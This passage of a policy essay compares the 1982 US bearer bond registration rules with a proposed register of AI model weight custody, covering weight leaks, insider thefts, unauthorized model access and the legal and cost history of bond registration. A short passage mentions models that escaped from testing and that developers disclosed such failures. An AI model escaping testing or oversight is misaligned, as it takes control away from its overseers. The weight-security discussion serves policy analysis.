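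RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how that make models better, as distinct from the weights. An employee can give away some of these insights in a short conversation, and a visitor can pick them up from a screen. They are spread over documents, code and people's memories, so a register of files could not track them as it might track weights, which somebody either has or doesn't have.

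### Known leaks and thefts

The clearest leak of a leading model's weights is still that of LLaMA in 2023. Meta announced the model that February and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Nobody had to break into Meta's systems, because so many outsiders already had legitimate copies. Meta knew whom it had approved, but if every recipient has an identical file, a list of recipients can narrow down the suspects without identifying who leaked it. The other leak that RAND counted, of a Mistral model in early 2024, also came from outside the developer.

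Later cases involve other kinds of secrets, or access to a model without its weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for China's benefit. The case confirms that insiders steal AI secrets for a foreign state, but the department described the stolen material as documents, not weights.

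In April 2026, a small group in a private chat reportedly got access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026) reports that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. They could use the model but were not reported to have its weights. This matters because Anthropic could still shut them out, which it could not do to someone with a copy of the weights.

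In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said nobody took weights, source code or customer data, according to Constantin (2026), *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. Prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed the engineer. He had entered no reported plea by mid-October and is presumed innocent. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that he remained in custody after prosecutors cited his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, the device was better suited to collecting plans and know-how than a terabyte of model weights.

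No theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have become public in 2026. This lack of reports is more reassuring about some kinds of theft than others. It is strong evidence that nobody has posted the weights of a leading closed model on the open internet, because thousands of people would have downloaded them and the press would have covered it, as it did with LLaMA.

The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence about theft by spies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If nine in ten such thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If only one in ten did, it should fall only to about 18 percent. These numbers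 are invented, but the experts' comments suggest the second case is closer to the truth.

A developer might also not know about a theft, because a skilled intruder leaves the original file unaltered, as SecurityWeek notes. A developer that finds out may have reasons to stay silent, and often has no duty to disclose the theft. In its coverage of the models that escaped from testing, KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, pointed out that no system required public disclosure of such events, although California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of this kind, but other developers may have had them too.

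### Hiding wealth and avoiding supervision

Tax evaders valued bearer bonds because they could sell them at any time, at a price they could look up, and nobody could connect them with the bonds until then. Stolen weights can be held just as anonymously, but they are much harder to turn into money. Their main illicit value is that the holder can use the model without supervision.

The people likely to misuse frontier weights differ from those who misused bearer bonds. Hiding income in bonds took little skill, and a single bond firm's office could do it for many customers. Most of these people had homes, businesses and reputations in the United States, so the threat of a tax penalty or prosecution could deter them. Someone who steals frontier weights needs more skill and, to use them, many chips. The most capable thieves work for foreign governments and have little to fear from an American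 regulator. Thieves would not register their copies, but a register could still make their work harder if it led developers and hosts to find and remove carelessly kept copies.

The harm is also harder to infer from the price with weights than it was with bonds. Someone who hid $80,000 from a 50 percent income tax cost the Treasury $40,000. Weights that nobody would pay much for could still help a terrorist group do enormous damage, if the group had no comparable open-weight model. Even a few unrecorded copies could therefore be a serious problem, which was not true of bonds.

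Investigators might still adapt the net-worth method by comparing the abilities of a company's model with the chips, staff and data the company is known to have, and asking whether it could have trained the model with them. An honest company with a new technique would also look suspicious, as would one that had used distillation, so a mismatch would only be a reason to investigate further. The comparison would also miss a holder who ran a stolen model privately and never showed anyone the results.

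## How the 1982 law ended most new bearer bonds

Section 310 of the Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982 (TEFRA) barred only the federal government from selling long-term bearer bonds to the American public. States, cities and companies could still issue them, but they or their investors lost certain tax benefits. Those benefits were worth so much more than the bearer form that issuers had little reason to use it.

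### The first registration rules, in 1980

Before TEFRA, a state or city could issue its bonds in either form, and nearly all chose bearer. Many bonds let the holder swap a bearer certificate for a registered one, but Roberts, the special master in South Carolina's lawsuit, found that very few holders did. Registered bonds were slow to transfer in a market used to bearer paper, so dealers paid less for the few that existed. None of the about 47,000 municipal issuers was powerful enough to change the habit alone.

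Congress started with two small parts of this market. In 1980 the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act made registration a condition of tax exemption for certain municipal energy bonds, and later that year Congress did the same for bonds that subsidised home mortgages. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation gave hidden inheritances and unreported income as the reasons. They also wrote that Congress did not think it appropriate to cover all tax-exempt bonds "at this time".

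### The tax gap and the 1982 bill

By 1982 the federal deficit was growing quickly, and Congress was looking for revenue. Roscoe Egger, the head of the IRS, presented new estimates of tax evasion at a Senate Finance Committee hearing that March. The estimated total was $31.1 to $32.2 billion for 1973 and $93.3 to $97.0 billion for 1981.

These amounts are estimates of the tax gap, meaning tax that people and companies owed and did not pay, though the Supreme Court later described them as unreported income. They include the effect of exaggerated deductions as well as hidden income. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the period, so the threefold increase was about 50% after inflation. Egger's table has separate lines for interest ($0.9 billion in 1973 and $4.1 billion in 1981) and capital gains ($2.0 billion and $9.1 billion), but none for bearer bonds.

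Egger also reported that taxpayers complied 97 to 99 percent of the time when the payer withheld tax, as employers do with wages, a little under 90 percent when the payer only reported the payment to the IRS and the taxpayer, and 60 to 80 percent when the payer did neither. A payer can report a payment only if it knows whom it is paying, and agents who paid bearer bond coupons did not know who owned the bonds. Much of the case for registration rested on this practical problem, which did not depend on how many evaders owned bearer bonds.

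The Treasury's first proposal, in February 1982, was narrower than the eventual law. It would have required registration of industrial development bonds. States and cities issue these bonds to finance private businesses, and the bonds made up more than half of the municipal market that year. State officials were much more worried about a separate proposal to limit what the bonds could finance. Five of the roughly fifteen state and local officials who testified in Congress opposed registration. Governor Hugh Carey of New York predicted that registration would raise the interest rate on each bond issue by a quarter to half a percentage point.

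Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House tax-writing committee, then introduced a bill covering nearly all bonds with terms of more than a year, including federal and corporate ones. John Chapoton, the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, testified in favour. He said the main benefit would be fuller reporting of taxable interest. He also raised concerns that people used bearer bonds to hide income, inheritances and gifts, and that criminals used them as a medium of exchange. His reservations concerned tax treaties and foreign investors.

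The states later complained, with some justification, that this testimony was anecdotal. The Treasury's only empirical study compared the cost of issuing a hypothetical $80 million bond in registered and bearer form. It found the registered version considerably cheaper, but most municipal issues were much smaller, and Chapoton did not use the study in his testimony.

In July the Senate Finance Committee combined parts of Rostenkowski's bill with one of its own. The committee argued in its report that a fair system of reporting and withholding was impossible while issuers kept selling large amounts of long-term bearer debt. It also expected registration to make income and property harder to hide, and to leave criminals with fewer substitutes for cash. It wanted bonds to remain easy to trade, so it allowed ownership to pass by book entry and made several exceptions.

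Registration attracted almost no attention after that. The Senate set aside twenty hours to debate the bill, and nobody mentioned registration. The House approved the final version on 19 August by 226 votes to 207, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 642*, but the vote covered a large package of tax and spending measures. President Reagan signed the bill on 3 September. In 1983 Congress repealed the act's withholding of tax on interest and dividends, shortly after it was due to begin, but kept registration.

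### Which bonds issuers had to register

Section 310, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-248* (1982), applies to what it calls a "registration-required obligation". This is any bond or other debt, unless:

- it is not of a type offered to the public;
- it matures within a year of issue;
- a private individual issued it;
- the issuer sold it abroad under arrangements reasonably designed to keep it away from American buyers.

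The last exception also required a bearer bond to pay interest only outside the United States and to carry a warning on its face that American holders would face tax penalties. Congress repealed most of this exception in 2010.

An issuer could not escape the registration requirement just by selling to a few buyers. The IRS's *Temporary Income Tax Regulations Under the Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act* (1982) based the requirement on whether investors could publicly buy or trade similar bonds. In one example, a town sells bonds to three local banks that say they intend to keep them. The town still has to register the bonds because similar bonds trade in the municipal market. A company's note to its own bank under a credit agreement is exempt.

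Someone who wanted to stay anonymous might have bought a series of one-year bearer notes instead. Congress anticipated this and let the Treasury extend the rule to any type of short-term or private debt that it found people frequently using to avoid tax.

The rule did not apply to existing bonds. The IRS confirmed that if a company had issued a bond in 1980 that its holder could convert between bearer and registered form, a buyer could have it changed to registered form in 1984 and back in 1985 without penalty. A thirty-year bearer bond from 1982 could lawfully circulate until 2012. Congress was therefore closing off the supply of new bearer bonds and waiting for the old ones to mature.

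An issuer could satisfy the rule by reissuing or replacing the certificate at each sale, or by making the right to principal and interest transferable only through a book entry that identified the owner. With book entry, the form of the paper mattered very little. In another IRS example, a town gives a bank a single bond in bearer form. The bank agrees not to pass on any part of it without a recorded transfer, and investors buy shares of the bond on the bank's books. The IRS treated this bond as registered.

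The Senate Finance Committee wrote that a broker's books would count as registration only if the system could reveal the "ultimate beneficial owner", and it expected the Treasury to require access to those books for tax enforcement. The government could then find an owner without keeping a national list of bondholders.

### The penalties

Congress required the United States and its agencies to issue every registration-required bond in registered form. It used the tax code to get other issuers to do the same.

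For state and local governments, the main penalty for issuing bearer bonds was the loss of the federal tax exemption on interest. Investors accept a lower rate on municipal bonds because of this exemption. The holder of a bearer bond would have owed the tax, but the issuer would have borne most of the cost because investors would have demanded a higher rate.

A company that issued a bearer bond faced three penalties. It could no longer deduct the interest from its taxable income, as businesses normally do. It could not subtract the interest from its "earnings and profits", a running total that determines how much of a payment to shareholders counts as a taxable dividend. And it owed an excise tax, for which section 4701 of the U.S. Code gives this formula:

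excise tax = 1% × principal × number of calendar years, or parts of calendar years, from issue to maturity

Because of the words "or parts", the tax counts a partial calendar year as a full one. A twenty-year bond issued on 1 July 1983 and maturing on 1 July 2003 falls in twenty-one calendar years, so the tax is 21 percent of the principal. The tax applies when the company issues the bond, whether or not it ever earns anything from the money.

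The law also penalized holders, who could not deduct a loss on a bearer bond and had to treat any gain as ordinary income instead of a capital gain. In 1983 the top federal rate was 50 percent on ordinary income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, so an investor in the top bracket with a long-term gain of $1,000 on a bearer bond would owe $500 instead of $200.

These two penalties did not apply if the bond's issuance was subject to the excise tax. In an IRS example, a company that sells three bearer bonds to an American investor owes the excise tax and loses its interest deduction, but the investor can still deduct losses and claim capital gains treatment. The penalties did apply to holders of bonds that were not subject to the excise tax, including municipal bearer bonds and bearer bonds sold abroad that ended up with an American. An American who had bought a bond sold abroad could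 avoid the penalties by promptly exchanging it for a registered bond, if the Treasury's regulations allowed it.

### Two $10 million bonds

Suppose a city borrows $10 million for twenty years on a registered bond at 9 percent, tax-free, and pays $900,000 a year in interest. Roberts found that losing the tax exemption would increase a state or local government's interest cost by 28 to 35 percent. If the city issued a bearer bond instead, it would lose the exemption and pay between $1,152,000 and $1,215,000 a year, a rate of roughly 11.5 to 12.2 percent. Over twenty years, the extra interest would total about $5 million to $6.3 million.

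An investor who pays 26 percent tax on a 12.15 percent bond keeps about 9 percent, the same as from the tax-free bond. Roberts's range therefore implies that the investors who set the price paid a tax rate of about 22 to 26 percent.

If a company borrows the same amount at 12 percent, on the bond that runs from July 1983 to July 2003, it pays $1.2 million a year in interest. It can deduct that interest if the bond is registered, which saves it $552,000 a year at the 46 percent corporate tax rate of the time. With a bearer bond it loses that saving and also owes $2.1 million in excise tax.

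| | Registered | Bearer |
|---|---|---|
| City: interest per year | $900,000 | $1,152,000 to $1,215,000 |
| Company: excise tax on issue | None | $2,100,000 |
| Company: interest per year, after tax | $648,000 | $1,200,000 |

The company's lost deductions add up to about $11 million over twenty years, or about $4.1 million at the start when discounted at 12 percent. With the excise tax added, the total penalty is more than 60 percent of the amount the company set out to borrow.

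An issuer would have needed an extraordinary reason to accept the penalty. Even at Governor Carey's higher estimate, registration would have cost the city half a percentage point, or $50,000 a year, about a fifth of the smallest likely penalty. Roberts thought the corporate penalties were probably even harsher than the municipal one.

The penalties also fell mainly on organisations that had little attachment to bearer bonds. James Thompson, the governor of Illinois, testified that he had not known his state's bonds were in bearer form before TEFRA. The state treasurers of Michigan and New Jersey said they would use whichever form the market preferred. Tax evaders did care about the form, but they did not decide what to issue. A register of model weights would be harder to introduce in this respect, because AI developers care a great deal about who knows where their weights are.

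### How depositories made registration cheap

By 1982 the securities industry had a system that spared sellers of registered bonds from mailing a certificate to a transfer agent and waiting for a new one to be issued at every sale. Without it, registration would have been a serious nuisance. Banks and brokers had set up depositories in the late 1960s and early 1970s because moving certificates between buyers and sellers had become expensive. The largest was the Depository Trust Company (DTC) in New York, a cooperative owned by the firms that used it.

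Immobilisation means keeping the certificates in a depository's vault and recording changes of ownership on the depository's books. A small brokerage with no account at the depository can use the system through a larger firm that has one.

Depositories began preparing to handle municipal bonds in 1981, when nearly all new ones were still in bearer form. They could immobilise bearer bonds too, but this took more work than immobilising registered ones. If a city sold $20 million of twenty-year bearer bonds in $5,000 certificates, the depository would have 4,000 certificates to guard and insure, and its staff would eventually have to clip and present 160,000 coupons. Registered bonds had no coupons, and the depository could swap many small certificates for a few large ones.

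According to Roberts, keeping a $20 million issue at the depository DTC cost more than $2,600 a year in bearer form and about $307 in registered form. Pure book entry, with one certificate for the whole issue and none for investors, cost $4.80 a year for an issue of any size. These figures cover only depository costs, and small issuers paid somewhat more overall to administer registered bonds. The IRS said it had allowed book entry liberally to reduce issuers' costs.

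By 30 September 1985, DTC held more than $144 billion of registered municipal bonds and more than $99 billion of bearer ones, together over 40 percent of all outstanding US municipal bonds. The bearer bonds in the vault were legally the same as those people kept at home, but they were much easier to trace, through DTC's books and then the broker's. Immobilisation could therefore create a trail of ownership without changing the bond's form.

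Robert Bowman, the Michigan treasurer, testified that the municipal market would probably have moved to registered book entry without TEFRA. Roberts accepted this and concluded that the law had only hastened the change. They may well have been right that the change was coming, since large investors did not want to handle certificates and were buying a growing share of the bonds. It is harder to judge when it would have happened. Hardly anyone had chosen registered municipal bonds while bearer ones were available, and even after 1983 most issuers still printed certificates. Lawyers and experts in the case could identify only 56 pure book-entry issues between December 1982 and October 1985.

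### The extension to mid-1983

The new rule was due to apply to bonds issued after 31 December 1982, less than four months after the president signed the act. By late October several state and local governments had told the Treasury and Congress that they could not be ready. Congress gave them until 30 June 1983. The extension covered only municipal bonds, so companies had to meet the original date.

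The states needed the time because bearer bonds were built into their laws. New Jersey had to amend 47 statutes, and its governor signed the changes on 1 July 1983. Kansas amended 86 provisions and repealed three. Illinois needed two acts, the second in 1984 to fix technical problems left by the first, and its legislators argued about how much the state should be allowed to borrow.

Many of these changes were minor but necessary. Michigan, for example, required an authentic signature on every bond certificate. That was manageable when the state printed each certificate once, but a registered bond may need a new certificate whenever it changes hands, so Michigan switched to printed copies of signatures. It also faced a problem that bearer bonds had not posed when someone used the state's freedom of information law to request the names of all registered owners of its bonds.

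The Public Securities Association, which represented bond dealers and had opposed registration in Congress, drafted a model law for states to adopt. New Jersey wrote its own law because the model law would have committed it to registered bonds permanently. New Jersey's version let the state go back to bearer bonds if Congress dropped the registration requirement.

### South Carolina v. Baker

South Carolina took its objections directly to the Supreme Court on 7 February 1983, before the rule applied to its bonds. The Court decided *South Carolina v. Baker* in April 1988 and rejected both of the state's constitutional arguments, according to the opinion reproduced on FindLaw. Seven justices voted to uphold the rule, Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, and Anthony Kennedy took no part.

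The first argument relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. South Carolina said that Congress was in effect dictating how it borrowed. The Court agreed that the tax penalty left no practical choice, and for this argument it treated section 310 as an outright ban on state bearer bonds. It still upheld the ban, relying on its decision three years earlier in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* that states must generally protect themselves from federal regulation through national politics, not the courts. South Carolina had not claimed that it had been shut out of that process or singled out. It did complain that Congress had acted on incomplete information, but the Court declined to second-guess the evidence behind a statute.

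The National Governors' Association, arguing alongside the state, added that Congress had commandeered the states by forcing them to pass new laws and run a registration scheme. The Court answered that section 310 regulated the states' own borrowing and did not tell them how to regulate anyone else. A state that wants to do something covered by federal rules often has to change its own laws first. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Court described section 310 more mildly, as a change in the tax treatment of private investments that did not order the states to enact anything.

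South Carolina's second argument looked stronger because it had a precedent. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court had held that the federal government could not tax the interest on state bonds, reasoning that a tax on income from a contract with a state amounted to a tax on the state.

The Treasury and Roberts argued that the Court could uphold the law without overruling *Pollock*, because Congress was taxing only the interest on state bonds that did not meet a reasonable condition. The Court rejected this argument because an unconstitutional tax does not become constitutional when the taxpayer can avoid it. It overruled *Pollock* instead. Since the late 1930s it had let the federal and state governments tax the salaries of each other's employees, and it saw no reason to treat bondholders differently. Investors would pay the tax, not the states, and the tax did not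 discriminate against those who dealt with states. The administrative costs of registration were not a tax.

O'Connor objected that a power to tax state bonds would threaten the states' independence by raising their borrowing costs. The decision did give Congress more power than section 310 needed, since its reasoning would also allow a tax on the interest from registered state bonds. South Carolina, which had sued to keep the option of issuing bearer bonds, therefore lost constitutional protection for the tax exemption on all its bonds.

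### After the rule applied

The municipal penalty brought in no revenue, because nobody incurred it. Roberts found no sign that it had stopped states and cities from borrowing. They issued $83 billion of new bonds in 1983, $102 billion in 1984 and $91 billion in the first nine months of 1985. Almost all municipal bonds had been bearer bonds before the rule applied, but no state or local government issued a bearer bond between then and Roberts's report in January 1987.

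## What bond registration achieved, cost and missed

Registration changed the form of American bonds almost completely, but it is much harder to tell how much it reduced tax evasion, because Roberts had no figure for how much evasion involved bearer bonds.

Even a good starting figure might not have shown whether registration reduced tax evasion, because Congress made several other changes at about the same time that could also have reduced it. The 1982 act also made brokers report their customers' sales of securities to the IRS. A year later Congress introduced backup withholding. *Bearer or Registered?* (2005), a tax lawyer's article on the bearer bond rules, describes this system, in which a payer keeps back part of an investor's interest if the investor has not supplied a valid taxpayer number. In 1986 Congress cut the top income tax rate, which made hiding income less rewarding.

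### What a tax inspector gained

The builder in the earlier example put $80,000 of unreported income into bearer bonds and could claim that he had bought them years before. If the bonds had been registered in his name, the transfer agent's records would have shown when he acquired them, and the excuse would probably have failed. Such records also help an inspector establish what an owner paid for a bond, and therefore the taxable profit when the owner sells it.

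But the states pointed out that a list of owners helps only an inspector who already knows the owner's name and the particular bond, because otherwise the inspector cannot tell which transfer agent to ask. Roberts accepted this as an imperfection.

The IRS also received little of the information automatically. Issuers did not report the interest on municipal bonds, since it was tax-exempt. Brokers reported sales, but they had to report sales of bearer bonds too. Transfer agents, who had the lists of owners, sent the IRS a report only when an issuer repaid a bond, although officials believed they could demand more from the agents. The gain was probably greater for taxable bonds, because paying agents could now report the interest on them.

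Registration made it harder to sell a municipal bond quietly. The seller of a registered bond needed a guaranteed signature and had to supply extensive information about the owner. Few people could do this without a broker, and the broker would report the sale.

### Running costs

The two sides in South Carolina's lawsuit jointly commissioned a study of what bearer and registered bonds cost issuers to administer. Researchers collected data from 39 issuers and 87 transfer agents, and an expert from each side helped write up the results. They found no significant difference between the two forms in the cost of issuing a bond. The yearly costs after issue depended on the size of the issue.

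| Size of issue | Cheaper form for the issuer | Saving over twenty years, per $1 million | Saving over twenty years, whole issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $575,000 | Bearer | $6,500 | About $3,700 |
| $1 million | Bearer | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| $25 million | Registered | $300 | $7,500 |
| $100 million | Registered | $500 | $50,000 |

The cost difference was too small to matter for issues between $10 million and $25 million. Small issuers paid more for registration because transfer agents charged a minimum annual fee. The extra cost for a $1 million issue was about $165 a year, and that estimate may be too high, since small issues usually mature in less than twenty years. Issues of $1 million or less were a fifth of all new municipal issues in 1983, but they raised only 1 percent of the money.

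Registration saved banks, brokers and investors money. Keeping a $1 million issue at the depository DTC cost about $148 a year in bearer form, $22 in registered form and $4.80 in pure book entry. If DTC held the whole issue, ordinary registration would save $126 a year, enough to offset most of the issuer's extra $165, although the saving went to other people. Investors who held bearer bonds themselves often paid a bank $3 to $7 to process each coupon, which would come to $120 to $280 for the forty coupons on a $10,000 bond.

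Roberts agreed with the states that most of the savings went to people other than issuers. Underwriters, the firms that buy new bonds from issuers and resell them, had cut their margins since 1983, but he thought registration probably didn't explain most of the cut. If Michigan's treasurer was right that the market was already moving to book entry, some of the savings would have come without the law.

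The states also had to pay for the changeover itself. New Jersey's treasurer said it took much of eleven temporary employees' time, plus hundreds of hours of overtime. The states gave no national total. Roberts called the costs "neither trivial nor extraordinary", which seems fair on this evidence.

### The dispute over interest rates

These sums are small compared with what a city would pay if investors demanded a higher interest rate on registered bonds. South Carolina originally claimed that registration would raise its interest rate by 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the states' experts later argued for 5 to 15. On a $10 million bond, the experts' range comes to $5,000 to $15,000 a year, or $100,000 to $300,000 over twenty years.

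Ideally, the experts would have compared new bearer and registered bonds that were otherwise identical and were issued at the same time. They couldn't, because the rule had worked so well that there were no new bearer municipal bonds.

The states' experts, Herman Leonard and John Meyer of Harvard, used a daily catalogue of bonds for resale to match 65 pairs of bearer and registered bonds on three dates between August 1983 and August 1985. By their preferred method, registered bonds yielded 12 to 28 basis points more than bearer ones, which would mean that investors preferred bearer bonds.

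The result did not hold up well. Leonard and Meyer had assumed that investors could claim a tax deduction that the IRS did not allow, and correcting this cut both 1985 estimates roughly in half, to 6 basis points. They had also put some bonds in the wrong category and included others that the issuer could repay early, which affects the yield. Eleven of the registered bonds dated from before the 1982 act, when registered bonds sold at a discount because they were awkward to trade. Removing all of these left 39 pairs. The catalogue also gave asking prices, not sale prices, and in two cases dealers offering the same bond differed by 22 and 75 basis points, more than the effect the experts wanted to measure.

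The government's experts, Donald Puglisi and Ingram Olkin, used far more data. They compared 4,220 new bearer issues from January 1981 to June 1983 with 2,377 new registered issues from July 1983 to April 1985. They used regression, a statistical method, to allow for other factors that affect interest cost, such as the issuer's credit rating and the length of the loan, and found that registered bonds were, if anything, cheaper for the issuer.

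The comparison was flawed because all the bearer bonds came from the earlier period and all the registered ones from the later period. If investors had become less worried about weak borrowers in 1984 and accepted lower rates from them, the whole reduction could have been mistaken for an effect of registration. The effects of credit rating and maturity on interest rates did change significantly between the two periods, and the experts could not separate those changes from the effect of registration.

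The government's second study, of resale prices, was worse than the states' version. About ten pairs of bonds came from a different issuer than the one recorded, and other pairs matched insured bonds with uninsured ones. The government's experts abandoned the study. The states' experts then corrected some of its errors and said it showed an 8.5-basis-point advantage for bearer bonds, but Roberts refused to rely on it.

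He found none of the studies conclusive and gave more weight to people who worked in the market. Richard Tauber of the bank Morgan Guaranty, a witness for the states, put the gap at 20 to 25 basis points in July 1983 and at no more than 5, and still shrinking, by January 1986. The government's market witnesses said there was no longer a gap, and two of them said traders had stopped asking which form a bond was in. Most likely, investors charged slightly more interest until they got used to registered bonds.

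The shrinking gap may also be evidence that evaders were not important buyers of bearer bonds. If they had been, old bearer bonds should have become more expensive once issuers stopped producing new ones, which does not appear to have happened. However, there were so many old bearer bonds that evaders could have bought what they needed without pushing up the price.

### Nominees

A nominee is a record owner who holds a bond on someone else's behalf. Most do so for convenience, as brokers do for their customers. The 1982 act directed the Treasury to write rules for chains of nominees.

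A tax evader can use a nominee too. The builder could have registered his bonds in a cousin's name and had the cousin pass him the interest. The transfer agent's list would correctly name the cousin as record owner, and an inspector searching it for the builder's assets would find nothing. But this required another person's help, and that person might talk to the IRS or keep the money.

### Old bonds and other hiding places

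Congress let existing bearer bonds remain in use until they matured. By a rough estimate from Roberts's figures, more than $250 billion of municipal bearer bonds were outside DTC's vault in September 1985. DTC held $243 billion of municipal bonds, a little over 40 percent of the total, so the total was about $600 billion. States and cities had issued about $235 billion since the rule applied, and nearly all of it was presumably still outstanding. Most of the other $365 billion must have been bearer bonds, and DTC's vault held only $99 billion of bearer bonds.

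Most of these bonds could probably be traced to their owners, because commercial banks owned about 42 percent of all municipal bonds and insurance companies another 15 or 16 percent, and both kept accounts that an inspector could examine. But someone who wanted an anonymous bond in 1985 could still buy one and might not have needed to replace it for twenty years or more.

Roberts also had no figures for how much money had moved into gold and the other substitutes that the states had named.

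### Bonds sold abroad

Congress deliberately left another gap in the 1982 act by making an exception for bonds sold abroad. It did so because the federal government and American companies were borrowing heavily from foreign investors in the early 1980s, and many of those investors bought bearer bonds through European markets and didn't want to give their names.

In 1984 Congress abolished a 30 percent tax on most of the interest that American borrowers paid to foreign investors. To benefit, holders of registered bonds had to identify themselves on an IRS form, but holders of bearer bonds sold under the foreign exception did not. *Bearer or Registered?* points out that this gave American issuers a reason to prefer bearer bonds when they borrowed abroad, the opposite of what the 1982 act was meant to do.

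The Treasury revised the conditions for foreign sales in IRS's *Registration Requirements with Respect to Certain Debt Obligations* (1990). The draft had seven requirements. Critics objected that an issuer could fail them through no fault of its own, and that a problem with a few bonds could disqualify the whole issue. The final version had three:

- For an initial period, normally forty days, the issuer and its dealers could not offer or sell the bonds to Americans or to anyone in the United States, apart from certain financial institutions and other exempt buyers.
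- They could not deliver the certificates for those bonds in the United States.
- Before the issuer paid interest or handed over the certificates, it had to receive a statement that the owner was not American or was in an exempt group.

This statement did not have to include the owner's name, and a bank or clearing organisation could sign it on the owner's behalf. The IRS estimated that the paperwork would take each respondent ten minutes a year.

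Such a light check could confirm only who the first buyers were. An American could buy a bond from a foreign owner a few months later. The law penalised American holders, but the IRS could enforce the penalties only against those it knew about.

Issuers could avoid the statement under a second set of rules by keeping the entire sale outside the United States. One phone call to or from someone in the country could make the issuer liable for the excise tax. The tax could apply to a foreign company with no other connection to the United States, so issuers and underwriters around the world adopted procedures to comply. Even the World Bank did so, although treaties exempt it from American tax.

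The exception lasted in much this form until 2010. That year, the U.S. Congress repealed most of it through the Hiring Incentives to Restore Employment Act (Public Law 111-147), in a part headed "Increased disclosure of beneficial owners". According to Mondaq's *Repeal of Bearer Bond Exception Effective March 19 2012*, American issuers could no longer deduct the interest on new bearer bonds, even those sold only to foreigners. The foreign holders would generally owe the 30 percent tax unless a treaty reduced it. Issuers had two years to prepare, but The Tax Adviser (2012) reports that the IRS was still answering basic questions about the change on 8 March, eleven days before it took effect.

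Congress kept the exception for the excise tax. The exception is of little use to American companies, because losing the interest deduction is enough to discourage them from issuing bearer bonds. It matters much more to foreign issuers, which often have no American tax bill to deduct interest from. They could still sell bearer bonds to investors outside the United States without paying the excise tax, as long as they followed the old rules on keeping the bonds away from Americans. The New York State Bar Association recommended in 2011 that the Treasury preserve those rules for foreign issuers.

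The IRS also made allowance for foreign markets where local law requires bonds to be in bearer form. In 2012 it agreed to treat a bond as registered if a clearing system held one bearer certificate for the whole issue and investors could get paper certificates only in an emergency, such as the clearing system collapsing or the issuer defaulting.

### Bearer shares

A bearer share is a share in a company that belongs to whoever holds the certificate. Someone who holds all of a company's shares in this form can own a house, yacht or bank account through it without being on any list of shareholders. Governments have been trying to get rid of bearer shares too. This is harder than getting rid of bearer bonds in one respect, because shares never mature and a ban on new ones would therefore leave the old ones in circulation indefinitely.

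The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering, including Recommendation 24 on the ownership of companies. Its reviews had found that countries were generally not very effective at preventing the misuse of companies. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) announced that countries would have to prohibit new bearer shares and have existing ones converted to registered shares or immobilised.

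FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) suggests about two years for the conversion. Until it is complete, holders should have to identify themselves to the company before they can use any shareholder rights. The standard exempts listed companies if disclosure rules already make their owners sufficiently clear.

The United Kingdom abolished bearer shares. City A.M.'s *Panama papers scandal* reports that British companies could not issue them after 26 May 2015 and had a year to convert existing ones. This dealt with old certificates much faster than Congress had dealt with old bonds. Owners could still register the new shares in a nominee's name, and FATF tightened its rules on nominees and bearer shares in the same revision.

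France had set a deadline much earlier, in a law of 30 December 1982, a few months after Congress passed the US registration rule. The French law gave holders of paper bearer shares eighteen months to have them recorded in an account. Those who missed the deadline lost their voting rights. After five years, the company had to sell any shares still on paper, and executives who failed to do so faced a financial penalty. France still has securities that it calls "bearer", but an authorised intermediary records who owns them.

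The British Virgin Islands, where many foreigners set up companies, introduced a custody system for bearer shares in 2005. A custodian keeps the certificate and is supposed to know who owns it, so investigators have someone to ask. ICIJ's *The hunt for bearer shares*, based on the leaked Panama Papers, reports that Mossack Fonseca, a large law firm, then moved its bearer-share clients to Panama, which did not introduce a similar system until 2013. ICIJ does not say how many clients there were, but the move shows that some of them cared enough about bearer shares to change countries.

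A later leak raised doubts about how much such firms knew. Lawther (2018), in *Fresh Leak Reheats Panama Papers Controversy*, reports that Mossack Fonseca could not identify the real owners of more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands. This figure covers all the firm's active companies there, so it does not measure how well custody of bearer shares worked, but it does show that a firm can administer thousands of companies without knowing who owns them. A government that relies on custodians therefore has to check their records before it needs them.

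### Why the change in form succeeded

Complying was far cheaper than not complying, even for the small issuers that gained least from registration. A town that borrowed $1 million at 9 percent might have paid an extra $165 a year to register the bond, but losing the tax exemption would have cost it at least $25,200 a year. Congress could also rely on depositories that already existed.

Owners had a reason to keep the list accurate, because the interest went to whoever was on it. France and FATF used voting and other shareholder rights as a similar incentive. Such incentives work only if the holder needs something from the issuer, and the holder of a model's weights doesn't.

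Congress could exempt old bonds from registration because they had repayment dates. Model weights don't expire, so if a government registered only new copies, older ones could stay in use unregistered for as long as anyone found them worth running.

The reforms were weakest where people could get something similar elsewhere, as Mossack Fonseca's clients did in Panama. AI users would also have alternatives, in foreign and open-weight models. Congress took 28 years to repeal most of the foreign exception for bonds, and American borrowers benefited from it until then.

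A tax inspector usually began with a person and looked for their bonds, whereas someone investigating a leak of weights would more often begin with a file and need to find out whose copy it was. As with the LLaMA leak, the investigator cannot work that out from a list of names if all the copies are identical.

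## What a register of weight custody would record

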